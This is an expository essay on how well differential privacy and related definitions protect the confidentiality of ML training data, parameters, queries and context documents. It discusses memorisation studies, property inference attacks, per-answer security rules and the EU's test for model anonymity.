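In general, a bound of τ for one entry gives only a bound of kτ for k entries, which guarantees nothing once kτ reaches 1. Under differential privacy, the group-privacy rule raises the permitted ratio from e^ε to e^(kε). If ε is 0.2, this ratio is 1.2 for one entry, 7.4 for ten and about 22,000 for fifty. The model may leak much less than this, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

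The hospital can close this gap by counting the whole family as one entry, but it would need 210 steps instead of 21 to bring the family's distance down to 0.024. The classifier would then report "yes" only 74% of the time even if all 101 patients had that label.

It is also hard to know how large a group to protect. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, point out that leaking a secret can do harm even when many people know it. More than 300 journalists corresponded for over a year about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, before publishing anything. If a model had trained on their emails, a guarantee for one journalist would have done little to protect the investigation.

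Deleting duplicates before training is a remedy with fewer drawbacks. If ten copies of an email are reduced to one, the bound for a single entry covers it again. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) found that repetition also drives memorisation in models trained on DNA sequences. But deduplication removes only identical or nearly identical copies. It would not remove the journalists' emails, which discussed the same secret in different words, or the X-rays of ten relatives, which all differ.

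### Training text in the output

A popular novel may appear on the web many times, in full or in quotations. Even if a language model can recite long passages of the novel, replacing one copy might hardly change the model. A small distance for that copy would therefore not show that the text is safe.

Such recitation does happen. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered between 4% and 96% of the first Harry Potter book from each of four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026), although most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

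A model can also reproduce a passage without having memorised it, because some continuations are easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten exactly. It did so for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of passages from articles written after the training data's cutoff date. Roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary prediction. When the model had to produce the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation than a short one.

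For whole books, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if the model gave it a higher probability than it gave any passage in a later book by the same author. They first removed the later book's quotations from older texts, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven". By this test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games*, a little under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

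Most of this memorised text would be hard to get out of the model. If the model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a probability p of reproducing a passage in one attempt, it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of extracting that passage at least once. Some memorised passages had a p of around 10⁻²¹, so reaching that chance at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts.

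The difference between 68.5% and 12.3% matters for confidentiality because observers have different aims. Someone who already has a text and can see the model's probabilities can detect even a very faint trace of it, while someone who wants to discover an unknown text has to make the model produce it. The random-replacement definition counts both detection and extraction as leaks. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and the model will almost certainly produce it within a stated number of queries. That measure is sensible for novels, whose contents are no secret, but too weak for a clinic's records, where a faint trace may be enough to reveal that someone was a patient.

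Google's tests suggest that developers can reduce how much training text their models reproduce. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports lower memorisation rates than for Google's earlier models, and an automated detector found no personal information in the outputs that counted as memorised. *VaultGemma* reports no detected memorisation in a test of about a million samples of the model's training text, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. However, a test on a random sample could easily miss a few badly exposed documents.

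### What is an entry in a body of text?

A language model's training text has no obvious units to count, as a hospital has patients. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes that researchers commonly protect one record, meaning a sequence of tokens, and argues for protecting everything that comes from one user instead. Sequences are convenient for training, but their boundaries can be arbitrary. A VaultGemma sequence could contain several unrelated documents, and one document could span several sequences.

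Brown and colleagues argue that no choice of unit would solve the problem, because secrets in text have no fixed boundaries. In their example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks about custody of her children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. If a developer removes everything Alice wrote, Bob's question and his message to Charlie still reveal the divorce. Removing the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the message to Charlie. A program that searches for sensitive phrases might find "divorce", but recognizing that the custody question reveals the same thing requires a good deal of knowledge about families.

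Whether a disclosure is a breach also depends on who receives it. When Bob texts a crisis line, the counsellor may pass his words to the emergency services if he is in danger, but not to his employer. A rule based only on the words can't distinguish these disclosures. Brown and colleagues say that the ideal guarantee would cover each secret wherever it appears, but that providing it would require knowing where every secret begins and ends. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people intended for the public.

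*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer by assigning each email to its sender and all its recipients. To protect Bob, its definition compares the real training set with one in which every email Bob sent or received has completely different text. If Alice writes to Bob, "I hope your recovery from surgery is going well", the guarantee covers this mention of Bob's surgery even though Alice wrote it.

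One email now belongs to several people, which makes training harder. Ganesh and colleagues limit the number of emails per person before training begins. In their small example, four people exchange five emails, and Bob is involved in four of them:

| Email | People involved | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, Bob | Yes |
| 2 | Alice, Bob, Charlie | No |
| 3 | Bob, Dana | No |
| 4 | Charlie, Bob | Yes |
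| 5 | Dana, Charlie | Yes |

(Ganesh and colleagues use letters instead of names.) Nobody is involved in more than two of the remaining emails, so a guarantee for two entries covers each person, but the developer loses two of the five emails. Finding the biggest set of emails that respects the limit is computationally hard for large collections, so Ganesh and colleagues use a simple method that gives a good set but not always the biggest. Their guarantee protects what the emails say, but not who wrote to whom.

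This definition protects information about Bob's surgery but not about Alice's divorce, because Alice neither sent nor received Bob's message to Charlie. A developer could also assign each message to everyone it mentions, but would then need software that can tell who "she" is in "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) protects only sensitive details and the surrounding words that would reveal them. This approach depends on finding the secrets first, as do the masks that Zhao, Li and Wang use.

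Brown and colleagues are right that no unit covers every secret in text, but this is a reason to state the unit clearly rather than abandon such guarantees. They accept that private training is better for an individual than ordinary training. Their own remedy also requires judgements about context, because the public web includes leaked emails and posts meant for a few friends.

### Facts about the whole training set

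Some owners care less about any single record than about what the records have in common. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) considers a company whose speech recogniser is better than its competitors' because of the recordings it learned from. A competitor with a copy of the program might want to know what kinds of speakers the company recorded. The paper describes an attack that resembles the later shadow-model attacks but tests for a property of the whole training set. The attacker trains many models, some on data with the property and some on data without it. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters and applies it to the target model.

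The first attack tested whether a speech recogniser had learned only from people who spoke English with an Indian accent. It examined the parameters for one speech sound at a time. It correctly identified 91% of the sounds from models trained on Indian accents, and 75% of the sounds it labelled "Indian" came from those models. Using only the five sounds that differed most between accents raised these figures to 98% and 95%.

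The researchers' second target was a program that separated web traffic from requests for website addresses. They trained 35 classifiers on web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and 35 on web traffic that never did. The attack recognised 93% of the items from the first group, and 95% of the items it labelled "Google" were labelled correctly.

These figures make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. They count fragments of models rather than whole models, and the training sets were extreme cases, with either only Google traffic or none. It would probably be harder to tell whether 20% or 30% of the traffic went to Google. The experiments still show that parameters can reveal properties that were not among the inputs, such as the speakers' accents and the websites' names.

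Differential privacy does not prevent a model from revealing facts about its training data as a whole. Ateniese and colleagues added noise while training a network-traffic model, and its parameters still clearly showed whether the data included Google traffic. They call differential privacy "utterly insecure" against their attacker, but it was designed to protect individual records, and its guarantee weakens as more records change. Suppose a bank trains a model on 10,000 loans, and a competitor wants to know whether 2% or 8% of the borrowers defaulted. The two cases differ in 600 records. Even if ε is only 0.1 for each loan, the definition allows the bank to be e^60 times as likely to produce a given model in one case as in the other, and e^60 has 27 digits.

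Default rates are a realistic concern. In *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) study companies that sell access to their models. They suggest that news of a high default rate could cause a run on a bank.

The bank could adopt a definition that protects the default rate specifically, by limiting the total variation distance between the distribution of models trained on data with a 2% default rate and the distribution of those trained on data with an 8% rate. This protects only the properties that the bank lists. It can't list them all, because a model that revealed no properties of its training set would have learned nothing.

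Hiding even one property may conflict with what customers are paying for. If the model gives accurate default probabilities, a customer can average them over a typical group of the bank's borrowers to estimate the bank's default rate. A model that only ranks borrowers by risk would reveal less but be less useful for setting interest rates.

Companies therefore often rely on defences without a formal guarantee. Yang and colleagues explain that adding noise reduces accuracy, so recent defences retrain the model to defeat a simulated attacker while staying accurate. These defences usually assume that the attacker won't adapt. Yang and colleagues let the attacker adjust to each change in the model, then adjust the model again, and repeat this many times. This test is much more realistic, but it cannot show that every other attacker would fail.

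### Parameters, questions and documents

A company can publish all its parameters and still meet the random-replacement definition, so the definition doesn't protect parameters that are themselves secret. The general definition of confidentiality works better here, because the company can decide who is authorised to have them.

Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, apply the definition to a biotechnology company that wants to train a secret drug-design model on several hospitals' records. Neither side wants the other to see what it contributes. In their system, CITADEL++, both sides upload encrypted files, and the decryption keys go only to programs running in a protected area of a processor that even the cloud provider cannot read. The hospitals also can't inspect the company's training code, which could be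 written to leak patient records. The system therefore cuts that code off from the network and adds noise to what the code computes from the records before passing the results on.

Chen and colleagues treat the confidentiality of the files and the privacy of individual patients as separate goals, with separate protections. They are right to, because the protected hardware keeps the records from the company during training but does not limit what the finished model reveals about those records. Their guarantees also depend on nobody breaking the hardware's protection, for example by measuring its timing or tampering with the machine.

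Secret parameters can also leak through answers. Yang and colleagues mention an attack from 2016 that works on simple models such as logistic regression, which computes a confidence score p from inputs x₁ to x_d by the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d.

Each query gives the observer one equation, and the model has d + 1 unknown parameters, where d is the number of inputs. If the scores are exact, eleven well-chosen queries are enough to calculate all the parameters of a model with ten inputs.

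Users' queries need protection too. When a radiologist submits a new patient's X-ray, that patient has no training entry to replace. A definition like the one for encryption suits this case, requiring that an outsider be unable to tell which of two X-rays the radiologist submitted. This is achievable because the radiologist, unlike the users of a published classifier, can hold a key. The company that runs the model can also use protected hardware to hide the X-ray from itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such hardware can conceal a user's input, the program and its output. But if the company later trains on the X-rays it receives, the original problem of protecting training entries returns.

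Documents that a model reads while answering a question are harder to protect. Suppose a hospital gives its assistant program Mr X's file so that it can answer his doctor's questions. The program may have learned nothing about him in training, but it can now repeat anything in the file. Random replacement would be the wrong test here, because a program that gave the same answers with another patient's file would be useless to the doctor. The hospital needs the program to reveal the file to some people and not to others.

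### Judging each answer

Villa and colleagues, whose theorem concerns the conflict between confidentiality and accuracy, propose a definition that can make this distinction. It uses a rule φ that takes as input the user's prompt, the context (any documents or instructions that the system supplies) and the result. φ outputs 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. For the hospital's assistant, φ could accept a summary of Mr X's file when the context shows that his doctor is asking, and reject the same summary when a visitor is.

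The attacker in their security game tries to make the system give an unacceptable answer. Systems sometimes do this without any attack, so Villa and colleagues subtract that baseline:

advantage = Pr[unacceptable answer under attack] − (1 − p),

where p is the probability of an acceptable answer when nobody is attacking. If p is 0.99 and an attacker gets an unacceptable answer 5% of the time, the advantage is 0.04.

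This approach does not require the data to be divided into entries. A rule against revealing Alice's divorce applies whether the model learned of it from one message or fifty, and whether it read them during training or a minute ago. A similar rule could forbid revealing a bank's default rate.

Someone has to write the rule, which is difficult. Villa and colleagues say that φ is "not implementable", so a real system can only approximate it. Every version of their proposal requires somebody to identify the confidential information, which they describe as another classification problem. Brown and colleagues consider this same problem unsolvable for ordinary text. Differential privacy avoids it by protecting every entry, whether or not it is secret.

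Villa and colleagues suggest dividing a system's work between two parts, one that proposes answers and one that accepts or rejects them. They prove that the system is secure if both parts are. This makes such systems easier to analyse, but most of the difficulty remains in the second part, which may have to be about as complex as the first.

The game also counts an attack as successful only if the system's answer breaks the rule. An attacker who has the parameters can use them to plan a prompt, but calculating Mr X's diagnosis directly from them doesn't count. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to protect documents and questions in a service that a company controls, but for a model that anyone can download, it cannot replace a limit on what training puts into the parameters.

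### When is a model anonymous under European law?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong interest in showing that a model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out a test in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024). A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Authorities have to decide case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

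The legal test is stricter than the random-replacement definition in some respects. It applies to personal data wherever they appear, so fifty copies of a phone number get no less protection than one. It can also protect Alice when only other people's messages mention her divorce. A model could meet the definition with a tiny τ for each message and still fail the legal test by repeating that she divorced.

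The legal test is more lenient in other respects. It considers what people are reasonably likely to do, whereas the definition covers every possible observer. Under the test, a passage that would take 10²¹ attempts to produce probably does not prevent anonymity if queries are the only way to get it. The test also does not protect a bank's default rate, because it is not personal data.

The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", and neither τ nor ε can be converted directly into one. Both limit how much one entry changes the model, while the opinion's test is how likely someone is to obtain personal data at all. A small ε for each person would be good evidence that this likelihood is insignificant, as would failed attempts at extraction, but a developer would still have to explain what counts as one person's data under the guarantee.

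Courts have also begun to consider whether a model contains its training data. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that memorised text can be an infringing copy both inside the model and in its outputs. The case was under appeal when they wrote in January 2026. It concerns copyright, so it does not decide when a model is anonymous. But if data protection authorities took the same view of memorised personal data, a developer could not make a model anonymous just by filtering its outputs.
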